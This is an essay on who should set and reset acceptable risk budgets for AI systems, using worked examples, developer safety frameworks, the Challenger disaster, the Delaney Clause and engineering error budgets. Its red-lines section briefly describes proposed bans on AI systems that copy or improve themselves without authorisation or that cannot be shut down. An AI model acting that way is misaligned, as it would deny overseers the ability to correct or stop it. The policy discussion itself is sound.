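# Who should reset acceptable risk budgets for AI systems when conditions change

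## What a risk budget is and what it means to reset one

A risk budget is the total harm, measured as probability times severity over a period, that a decision-maker has agreed to tolerate from a system. Engineers and regulators have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

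An AI system changes more than an aircraft or a reactor does. Its developer may release a more capable version within months, its users may multiply, and criminals may find new ways to exploit it. A budget that suited the old conditions may then be too loose or too tight, and someone has to decide whether to change it.

Risk here means the chance of harm combined with its size. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a way to track an AI system's risk while it is in service. They calculate risk as R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where p(ω) is the probability of outcome ω and L(ω) is the amount of harm it does. The system is within its budget, B, when R ≤ B. They divide B among the system's data, hardware and models but test only the total, so one part can exceed its share if another stays far enough below its own. Multiplying probability by severity treats one near-certain death as equal to a one-in-a-thousand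 chance of a thousand deaths, which some regulators reject. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

The probabilities depend on much besides the model, including exposure (how often, and by how many people, a system is used or encountered) and safeguards (measures that lower the risk). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, lists safeguards such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Safety engineers distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them, and the budget applies to the remaining risk.

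Two kinds of threshold are used alongside the budget. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity, such as releasing a model, may not go ahead without changes. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt, and it serves as a proxy for a risk threshold. Usage varies a good deal. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that no universally accepted definitions exist, and Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds" in 2023.

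### A worked example

If an AI service is used 100 million times a year and its operator has agreed to tolerate one expected serious harm a year, meaning one on average, each use may carry a risk of 1 in 100 million. If the harms occur independently, a service exactly on budget will have none in about 37% of years and three or more in about 8%, so a single year's count does not prove whether the operator stayed within budget.

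Now use grows to 1 billion. The model is the same and each use is as safe as before, but the expected harm is ten a year. The operator has three ways to respond:

- cut the risk per use tenfold, to 1 in a billion, with better safeguards;
- cap use at 100 million;
- accept ten harms a year.

Only the last is a reset. The other two keep the old budget and require the operator to do engineering work or lose business.

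The result depends heavily on the unit. Had the operator written the limit as "1 in 100 million per use", the growth would not have breached it, and harms would have reached ten a year without anyone deciding to accept them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a similar "failure budget" for companies that use language models. It counts severity-weighted failures per thousand requests, so a tenfold rise in both leaves the rate unchanged. Aviation's limit per flight-hour works the same way, while nuclear limits per reactor-year do not grow with the electricity a reactor sells. A rate can be justified because more use usually brings more benefit. But it amounts to a yearly budget that rises automatically with use, and whoever chose the unit decided in advance to allow that rise, perhaps without noticing.

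### Re-estimating, reallocating, resetting

Re-estimating means changing the figure for how much risk there is while leaving the tolerated amount alone. Suppose the operator studies its logs and finds that each use carries a 1 in 500 million risk of harm. At 1 billion uses a year, it should expect two harms instead of the ten it had feared. It is still over its budget of one, but by much less.

Reallocating means dividing the same tolerated amount differently among uses, times or parts of a system. The operator might have assigned half of its one expected harm to ordinary chat and half to medical advice, and might now move to 0.2 and 0.8. The total stays at one, but medical users may not see the change as neutral, since the operator now tolerates more harm to them. US rocket launches were once subject to separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler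 and colleagues recount that regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. The old limits sum to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million, so this was a reallocation that also raised the total slightly. The combined limit also let one hazard use allowance that the others left unused.

To reset is to change the tolerated amount itself, upwards or downwards.

People confuse re-estimating a risk with resetting the budget partly because a lower estimate and a higher budget both let a release go ahead. But the likelihood of a harm is a question of fact, and evidence can show an estimate to be wrong. How much harm to accept is a judgement about whose interests count and for how much; *Evaluation Blindness* calls it "a business and legal decision, not a technical one". A developer under pressure to release can either lower the estimate or raise the budget. Koessler and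 colleagues argue that writing down a threshold beforehand makes it harder to reason one's way to a convenient level of acceptable risk, but they concede that it also strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate.

### Why developers state capability thresholds

The three acts are easy to tell apart in the example because the budget is a number. AI developers have mostly not published such a number. Instead, they publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and capability thresholds are the first element on its list. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the frameworks typically use two types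 of threshold in sequence, which together set when a developer should add assessments or safeguards and when it should pause or restrict a model.

The main reason is that risk is harder to measure than capability. A developer can test a model's capabilities by giving it a set of biology or hacking tasks and scoring the results. To estimate risk, it must also know who would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to count, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. They add that rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field, and that researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on hostile groups. The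 Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives much the same account in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It describes capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds, which are the most direct measure but hard to apply, and limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

Koessler and colleagues still want developers to use risk thresholds, and to derive capability thresholds from them in three steps. First, the developer defines how much risk would be too much. Second, it builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. In one such path, a terrorist group steals the model, designs and builds a biological weapon with its help, and uses the weapon. Third, the developer works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold,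 and which safeguards would bring it back below. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards.

Suppose that, in the worked example, one in a million of the 100 million yearly uses is an attempt at serious harm, and 1 in 100 of those attempts succeeds with the model's present help. That makes 100 attempts and one expected harm a year, which is exactly the budget. If a more capable version would let 1 in 10 attempts succeed, the expected number of harms would rise to ten. The capability threshold therefore belongs at the point where the success rate passes 1 in 100, and beyond it the operator needs a further safeguard, such as a filter that stops nine attempts in ten. If instead the number of attackers doubles while the model stays the same, the expected number of harms rises to two, twice the budget, even though the model has not passed the threshold.

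Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that current capability thresholds often leave out external factors such as the threat landscape, which makes it harder for developers to justify and calibrate their safeguards. A capability threshold depends on assumptions about attackers, exposure and defences, so it goes out of date when those assumptions no longer hold.

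Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. They allow that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds no longer keeps risk to an acceptable level and still leave it in place, either because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability brings substantial benefits. In the first case the dispute is still about re-estimation, but in the second the company has tolerated more harm than it said it would, which is a reset even though no published figure has changed.

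An outsider would have trouble noticing that a developer had reset its risk budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers "spend" on one capability or another. For a given tolerance and level of capability, there is a minimum level of safeguards, and fixing any two of the three determines the third. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Suppose the developer then raises the trigger to 70% without changing the security requirement. It may have learned that the test overstates real hacking ability, which would be a re-estimate, or it may have decided to accept more than a 1% risk, which would be a reset. If the developer has published the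 1% limit, readers can at least ask for the new calculation. Otherwise, nobody outside can tell which of the two has happened.

According to Campos and colleagues, no developer explicitly stated its risk tolerance in early 2025; each set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. This has changed little since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 20% for defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not link its capability thresholds to a maximum chance of such harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the published thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based.

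European rules allow for this practice. Developers who sign the Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, though the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers set the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, so that they cannot change it just before a release.

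### Which changes call for which act

Six kinds of change can unsettle a budget. The table applies each to the worked example.

| What changes | In the example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new version gives attackers better help | Re-estimate, then add safeguards or restrict the model if the total exceeds one |
| Exposure | 100 million uses become 1 billion | Re-estimate the yearly total; perhaps reallocate among uses |
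| Attackers | More people attempt harm, or they learn to evade the filter | Re-estimate |
| Knowledge | Incident data show the risk per use to be higher or lower than the operator thought | Re-estimate, in whichever direction the data point |
| Benefits | The service turns out to save many lives, or to be of little use | Consider a reset; reallocate if the benefit lies in one use |
| Rivals' conduct | A competitor offers a similar service with weaker safeguards | Re-estimate if attackers behave differently as a result; whether to reset is in dispute |

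The first four change how much harm to expect, but none is by itself a reason to tolerate more. An operator whose uses have grown tenfold may well want a bigger budget, but it has to argue that the benefits of the extra uses justify one. The Code of Practice's examples of grounds for updating a model's risk report include changed capabilities, changed use, serious incidents or near misses, and evidence that earlier tests were unsound. These are likewise reasons to estimate the risk again, not to accept more of it.

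Benefits are different because they directly affect how much risk is tolerated. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits, or higher costs of reducing the risk, can justify a looser threshold. But they say benefits should be weighed when someone defines the threshold, and that the familiar advice to ignore benefits above the unacceptable level applies later, when someone uses it. An operator that brings up benefits only after finding itself over budget has therefore reopened the question of where the threshold should be.

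Rivals' conduct is the hardest to classify. A competitor's careless release can change the facts about a service's risk, for instance by drawing attackers away from it. Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose. Under that approach, one company's lax standards can give another a reason to loosen its own limits.

### Who might decide

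A rule written in advance can determine how the budget changes, in which case whoever wrote the rule makes the real decision. Inside a developer, the decision could fall to the managers who run research and products, to a chief risk officer or to the board. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assign four responsibilities: oversight, normally to a board committee; ownership of the risk, to the executives whose work creates it; support and monitoring, to an executive without that conflict of interest; and assurance, to internal or external auditors. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, examines how developers should interpret these responsibilities. The Code's four descriptions all concern the processes for assessing and reducing risk, and none specifies who sets the acceptable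 level.

An auditor can check whether a developer has kept to its budget and can challenge its reasoning, but does not set the budget in Campos and colleagues' scheme. A regulator can set it, as in aviation, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice. A legislature could set the budget itself or tell a regulator how to set it. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety regime, and concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The public usually takes part through consultations, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that would include a range of affected groups.

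These possibilities lead to four positions on resetting. The first is that nobody should change the budget, so the system has to adapt to it when conditions change. The second is that the budget should change only by a rule fixed in advance, such as one that ties it to measured benefits. The third is that developers should revise their own budgets, since they know their systems best and see the changes first. The fourth is that the decision should belong to an outside authority that does not build or sell the system and can bind those who do. Several proposals divide the power to reset, most often by making it easier to lower a budget than to raise one.

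## The case for a limit that does not move

On the strictest view, nobody may raise a risk budget once it is set, whatever changes later. Defenders of this view worry about who will ask to change it and when. They can hold the view without thinking that the original figure was exactly right.

### The precommitment argument

Precommitting means giving up an option in advance because one expects to misuse it later. The argument for precommitting to a risk budget has five steps.

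1. A limit costs nothing while the system stays well inside it, so nobody asks to loosen it then. Requests come when the limit is about to stop something.
2. The person who asks is usually the one whom the limit would stop. That person gains from a looser limit, while most of the extra harm falls on others.
3. The gain is largest at that moment, because the money is already spent and customers are waiting.
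4. The same person often holds most of the evidence and chooses how to present it, so a bad request can look as convincing as a good one.
5. If nobody can reliably tell the two apart, refusing every request may do better than judging each on its merits.

The example of the AI service with a budget of one serious harm a year shows the second and third steps. Suppose the operator earns one cent per use. If demand is 100 million uses a year, a cap at that level costs it nothing, so it would readily agree to one. Once demand reaches 1 billion, the cap costs it $9 million a year, nine-tenths of what it could earn. The operator then has a strong reason to argue that the harm is less bad than before, even though it is not.

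The fifth step depends on three quantities: the share p of requests to loosen the limit that should be granted, the benefit b of granting a good one, and the harm c from granting a bad one. Refusing every request is better than granting every request when pb < (1 − p)c. If c is 50 times b, refusing is better unless more than about 98% of requests are good. But this assumes the reviewer cannot tell good requests from bad. A reviewer with independent evidence and no stake in the answer could do better than refusing everything, and much of the disagreement over fixed limits is about whether such a reviewer exists.

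A fixed limit may also encourage operators to pay for safeguards early, before they reach it. They have less reason to do so if they expect the limit to be relaxed.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to a seal in one of the booster rockets and to years of decisions about how much damage to such seals was acceptable.

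The boosters were built in segments. At each joint, a pair of rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick held back the hot gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings, so the original criterion amounted to no erosion. A written NASA rule from 1977 also required such a system to be "fail-safe", meaning the crew had to be able to survive the failure of one part. The joint met that rule only if the second ring would seal when the first did not.

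By the end of 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, had accepted test evidence that the second ring might not seal, which meant the joint broke the rule. On 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch, Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

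The accepted damage then grew.

| Launch | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, and accepted it |
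| January 1985, with the rings at 53°F | Soot beyond the primary rings, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Accepted the risk; Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and a secondary ring that had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, imposed the bar on launches and then waived it six consecutive times. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the bar or the waivers. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested that his criteria for flight had risen as the damage rose. Repairs went slowly. Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985, and in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.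 The slow progress fits the worry about incentives, since the shuttle could keep flying without a new joint.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but said he would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, signed a recommendation to launch.

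The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position against its engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". Lund testified that the usual burden of proof had flipped that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explains the launch as a result of "normalization of deviance", not of managers knowingly gambling. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines the term as the process by which departures from norms, here safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision to launch made sense to the people who made it. The shuttle had problems with many parts on every mission, so an eroded ring did not stand out as a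 warning. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she said that "they continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

Vaughan's account arguably supports a fixed limit more strongly than the story that people knowingly gambled. Threats of punishment might deter people who know they are gambling, but they won't deter people who sincerely believe that nothing has changed. Those people also won't notice when they should ask for help. A limit written down years earlier at least gives them something to compare their current practice with.

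But it is also hard to say what should have stayed fixed. Nobody at NASA proposed to accept a higher chance of losing a crew. Managers calculated how deep the erosion could go, tested rings with pieces cut out of them, and concluded that the shuttle was still safe enough. On paper they were re-estimating the risk, and they could have claimed throughout to be within a fixed budget for lost shuttles, so such a budget would not have stopped them. A ban on any erosion would have stopped them, since an inspector can see erosion. But it would also have grounded the shuttle after its second flight and delayed the 22 successful missions that followed.

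Mulloy's protest is also a problem for defenders of a fixed limit. He was asking Thiokol to leave settled criteria alone, and a rule against all late changes, whether stricter or looser, would have supported him. Properly stated, the precommitment argument applies only to changes that allow more harm.

### The Delaney Clause

NASA's managers could waive their own rule, but officials cannot waive the Delaney Clause in American food law. The clause, adopted in 1958, bans food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however low the risk to people (DLA Piper, *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause*, 2025). Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960 (Covington, *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization*, 2025).

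Courts twice stopped regulators from softening the Delaney Clause. In 1987 an appeals court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a colouring on the ground that its cancer risk was trivial, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1992 another court rejected the same reasoning from the Environmental Protection Agency, which had wanted to keep certain pesticides in use.

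The wording stayed the same for decades, but its effect became stricter. In the 1950s chemists commonly measured traces in food in parts per million. By the 1990s they could often measure parts per billion. A residue of half a part per million would once have escaped notice, but it was now 500 times the smallest amount they could detect. Toxicologists also tested more substances on animals and found more that caused cancer. The law therefore allowed less risk in practice, although nobody had decided that it should. The AI service's limit per use has the opposite fault, since it lets total harm rise without anyone deciding to allow it.

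The clause became hard to defend for pesticides. It covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, while raw produce fell under a more flexible standard that let regulators weigh benefits. The same chemical could therefore be lawful on a tomato but unlawful in tomato paste. The clause could also keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while an older product that was more dangerous in other ways stayed on sale. After the 1992 ruling, the agency faced having to withdraw approvals for pesticides whose cancer risk it considered negligible. Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which took pesticide residues out of the clause and set one standard for raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". After nearly four decades, Congress had publicly reset the limit for pesticide residues from zero to a small tolerated risk.

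The clause for colourings survived, and in January 2025 it led FDA to ban Red No. 3, a dye that American food makers had used since 1907. Two feeding studies published in 1987 had found thyroid tumours in male rats given large doses. In its order in the Federal Register (2025), FDA concluded that these tumours had little relevance to people, because they arose through a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive, and because studies had found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The highest human intake was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while a dose of 35.8 had no effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, though those two figures give about 143. FDA found that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, but the clause still required a ban. Food makers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers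 of medicines taken by mouth have until January 2028.

Supporters of fixed limits can point out that the clause worked as intended when FDA turned down commenters who asked it to use its discretion, and critics can point out that FDA banned something it believed to be safe. Both are right, because the clause fixes more than the amount of acceptable risk. It applies if a substance can cause cancer at all, so evidence that the risk at ordinary doses is tiny makes no difference. Under a fixed budget of, say, one expected cancer a year, FDA could have re-estimated the risk and kept the dye without tolerating more harm.

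So a defender of fixed limits faces a trade-off. Letting operators re-estimate the risk allows them to do what NASA did, but forbidding it means regulators will sometimes ban things that are safe.

A rigid rule also needs someone to enforce it. The FDA had concluded by 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in male rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year. But it left its approval for food in place for another 35 years, and acted only after campaign groups petitioned it in 2022.

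### Red lines for AI

The closest counterpart in AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that would apply "under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a few senior people in the industry, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

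The organisers leave the specific list to scientists and diplomats and endorse none themselves, but they give examples of two kinds. Some would restrict what people do with AI. People could not hand nuclear launch decisions to it, use it for mass surveillance or social scoring, or use it in weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others would restrict the systems themselves. Developers could not build a system that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation, or one that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. They also could not deploy a system that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction.

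A treaty would set the same prohibitions everywhere, so that companies could not move to a laxer country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance independently. The main difference from the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves is that no one setting or enforcing these limits would build or sell AI. The organisers cite those frameworks as early red lines, including OpenAI's commitment to halt development above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

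Progress has been slower than the deadline implies. By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six areas of danger came up at each, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and hacking. Their plan for the end of the year is more modest than the headline demand. They aim for a UN resolution or a ministerial statement that would open treaty negotiations.

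Some of the example prohibitions would also move with circumstances. One covers systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so it would allow more hacking ability whenever defenders became faster. Another covers persuasion beyond the level of human experts. These limits may be sensible, but as with the Delaney Clause, only their wording is fixed.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends dealing with vague wording by defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Developers would have to show before release that their systems stay on the acceptable side. The essay concedes that they probably could not show this for many current language models.

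### Which quantity stays fixed

The main objection is that the instruction "keep the limit fixed" is incomplete because it leaves open whether to fix the limit per use or the yearly total. When use changes, as it did when the AI service grew to 1 billion uses, holding one fixed changes the other. The table extends that example in both directions.

| Uses a year | Expected harms if the rate stays at 1 in 100 million | Rate needed to keep expected harms at one |
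|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

With a fixed total, the rates in the lower rows may be impossible to reach. A fixed total would also, oddly, allow the operator to make each use ten times more dangerous if use fell to 10 million.

A defender of a fixed limit therefore has to say whether it fixes the rate of harm per use or the total harm, and the choice should depend on who bears the harm. If the harm falls on the users themselves, who also get the benefit, a fixed rate is reasonable, because each user faces the same odds however many others there are. If it falls on everyone, as an engineered epidemic would, bystanders care about the total and gain nothing from a constant rate. The operator could also keep both limits, in which case the rate limit would be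 stricter below 100 million uses and the total limit would be stricter above that.

Even a fixed total protects the public only if it covers every provider. If ten companies each have a budget of one harm, the combined budget is ten harms. This gives the Global Call's supporters a reason to want a treaty rather than a set of company promises.

When critics complain that a fixed total is impossible to meet, defenders reply that the limit can stay the same while the methods of meeting it change. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, nuclear regulators require extremely low failure probabilities before anyone may run a plant, even if the would-be operator does not yet know how to build one that reliable. The required level of safety should depend on what people need, not on what developers can currently achieve. The shuttle's history supports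 this up to a point. NASA's fail-safe rule specified what a joint had to survive and left the design open, and in August 1985 Thiokol sent NASA 43 possible designs for the joints between booster segments. But some would have taken years to introduce, so following the rule would have meant grounding the shuttle while engineers worked on the joints.

A fixed limit lets developers choose how to meet it only if it limits an outcome. A cap on expected harm, for example, leaves a developer free to try better filters, tighter access or a different design. A ban on a type of AI system would work like the Delaney Clause, under which a manufacturer cannot make Red No. 3 acceptable by using less of it and has to find another dye.

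Until a better method arrives, the activity has to stop or shrink, and people lose its benefits. Suppose the AI service gives medical advice and saves one life for every 50 million uses. At 1 billion uses a year, it saves 20 people and seriously harms ten. Holding it to 100 million uses prevents nine of those harms but gives up 18 of the lives saved. A defender of the fixed limit can answer that the operator will usually supply the estimate of lives saved, at the moment when it most wants a larger budget. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a much weaker one if independent researchers have measured the benefit. The case for a fixed limit is strongest where the harm is irreversible and falls on people who never agreed to it, because no later benefit can make up for a mistake.

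## The case for adjustment by a rule fixed in advance

Unlike a fixed limit, a rule written in advance can account for real changes in conditions, and it can do so without reopening the argument each time. Its author states how a limit will change when failures become more common, a safeguard weakens or use grows, before anyone knows whom the rule will stop. An operator who later wants a higher limit has to show that the stated conditions hold, which is harder than pleading a special case. A computer can also apply the rule thousands of times a day, while a committee might meet once a month.

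Engineers already use adjustment rules set in advance to plan robots' routes, run websites, correct forecasts and monitor aircraft. In each case, somebody chose one quantity to hold constant while another changes.

### Moving risk between the steps of a mission

A chance constraint is an upper limit on the probability that a plan fails. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, applied one to an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. The vehicle makes better maps when it travels close to the bottom, but currents can push it into the rock. Its operator cares about the chance of losing it at any point in the mission, so the limit, D, applies to the mission as a whole. The planning software gives each step i an allowance dᵢ, and the allowances may sum to no more than D.

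A result called the union bound makes this safe. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the chance of a crash at each step is within that step's allowance, the chance of a crash anywhere is no more than D. This holds even when failures are connected, as when one strong current endangers several steps. The bound is conservative because the sum counts twice any case in which two failures occur together. For example, two independent risks of 10% sum to 20%, but the chance of at least one failure is 19%.

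Dividing D equally is safe but wasteful. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a teaching note from MIT, illustrate this with a racing car. A driver who cuts close to the edge of the track gains the most time at a corner, so that is where the driver should use most of the permitted risk. Ono and Williams's algorithm finds such a division by repetition:

1. Divide D equally among the steps.
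2. Turn each allowance into a safety margin, and find the best path that stays outside the margins.
3. Identify the steps where the path presses against its margin and the steps where it has room to spare.
4. Take some of the unused allowance from the steps with room, and share it equally among the steps that are pressed.
5. Plan again, and stop when the path no longer improves much.

Suppose the vehicle must cross a flat seabed, an underwater mountain and a gentle slope, with D set at 3%. Only the mountain forces it to the limit of its margin.

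| | Flat seabed | Mountain | Gentle slope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting allowance | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| Risk that the best path takes | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.40% | 1.50% |
| Allowance after one round | 0.37% | 2.05% | 0.58% | 3.00% |
| Allowance after two rounds | 0.18% | 2.37% | 0.45% | 3.00% |
| Where the allowances settle | 0.10% | 2.50% | 0.40% | 3.00% |

In each round, a step with room to spare keeps 0.3 times its old allowance plus 0.7 times the risk it takes, which are the weights Ono and Williams used in their test. For the flat seabed that gives 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37. The two easy steps release 1.05 percentage points in the first round, and the mountain receives all of it. (For simplicity, the example assumes that the risk at the easy steps does not change as the path does.)

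This is pure reallocation, since D never changes, but the vehicle's actual risk has doubled from 1.5% to 3%. Ono and Williams's simulation, which used real depth data from Monterey Bay and a limit of 5%, shows the same effect. An older, more cautious method produced a plan that crashed less than once in 100,000 runs. Their method's plan crashed in 3.7% of runs, still within the limit, and the vehicle's average height above the seafloor was 44% lower. An over-generous limit would have done little harm under the older method, because the risk never came near it. Setting the right limit matters more under an efficient rule, because the rule uses up the budget.

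*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small automated aircraft whose passengers, rather than its software, decide how much risk to accept of entering a storm or a no-fly zone, such as 0.001%. The mathematics allows any figure up to 50%. It makes sense for passengers to decide how much they will risk in a storm, but a no-fly zone may protect people on the ground, who are not consulted.

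Several vehicles can also share one risk budget. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (2009) treats risk as a good that vehicles buy and sell in a simulated market, where the price adjusts until supply equals demand. AI companies could in principle trade shares of a combined budget in the same way, but someone would first have to set the total.

### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, give each service an error budget, the amount of failure it may have in a set period. A service with a 99.9% uptime target may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them.

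According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set a reliability target and a monitoring system measures performance against it. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out. This rule addresses a conflict of interest much like the one behind the precommitment argument. Google judges developers largely on how fast they release features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. The budget keeps the two groups from settling each dispute by bargaining, which would favor the better negotiators, and gives developers who want to keep releasing a reason to test their work more carefully. Google adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

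The target itself is a business decision. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because it cared more about adding features quickly. Google also tries not to beat its targets by much, since it sees unused budget as a missed chance to develop faster. As with the underwater vehicle, the rule encourages people to use what the budget allows.

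Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets out such a rule for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts every release except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

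In practice, the rule is not always applied strictly. Google Cloud (2018) considers an outage that uses up a month's budget in one day. The rule would then freeze releases for a month, which Google Cloud concedes "may not be acceptable", and it recommends at least slowing them sharply. In another set of scenarios, engineers block releases when the budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting such targets, recommends that if some of those involved do not want to apply the policy after a service has exhausted its budget, they return to the stage of approving the policy. Defenders of a fixed limit think nobody should be renegotiating at that point.

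The same guide comes close to giving a rule for resetting the target. It recommends loosening the target if a service misses it but customers are satisfied, and tightening it if the service meets it but customers are unhappy. Either change would be a true reset, but the owner of the target, usually a product manager, still has to make it.

Judging a website's failures by customer satisfaction is sensible because the customers are the ones who suffer them, and most can simply try again. An AI service, however, could satisfy every customer while helping one of them attack somebody else. The four-week window is also a poor fit for serious harm. A team can start releasing again once old outages drop out of the calculation, but an operator cannot reasonably disregard a death after four weeks.

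### Correcting forecasts after each mistake

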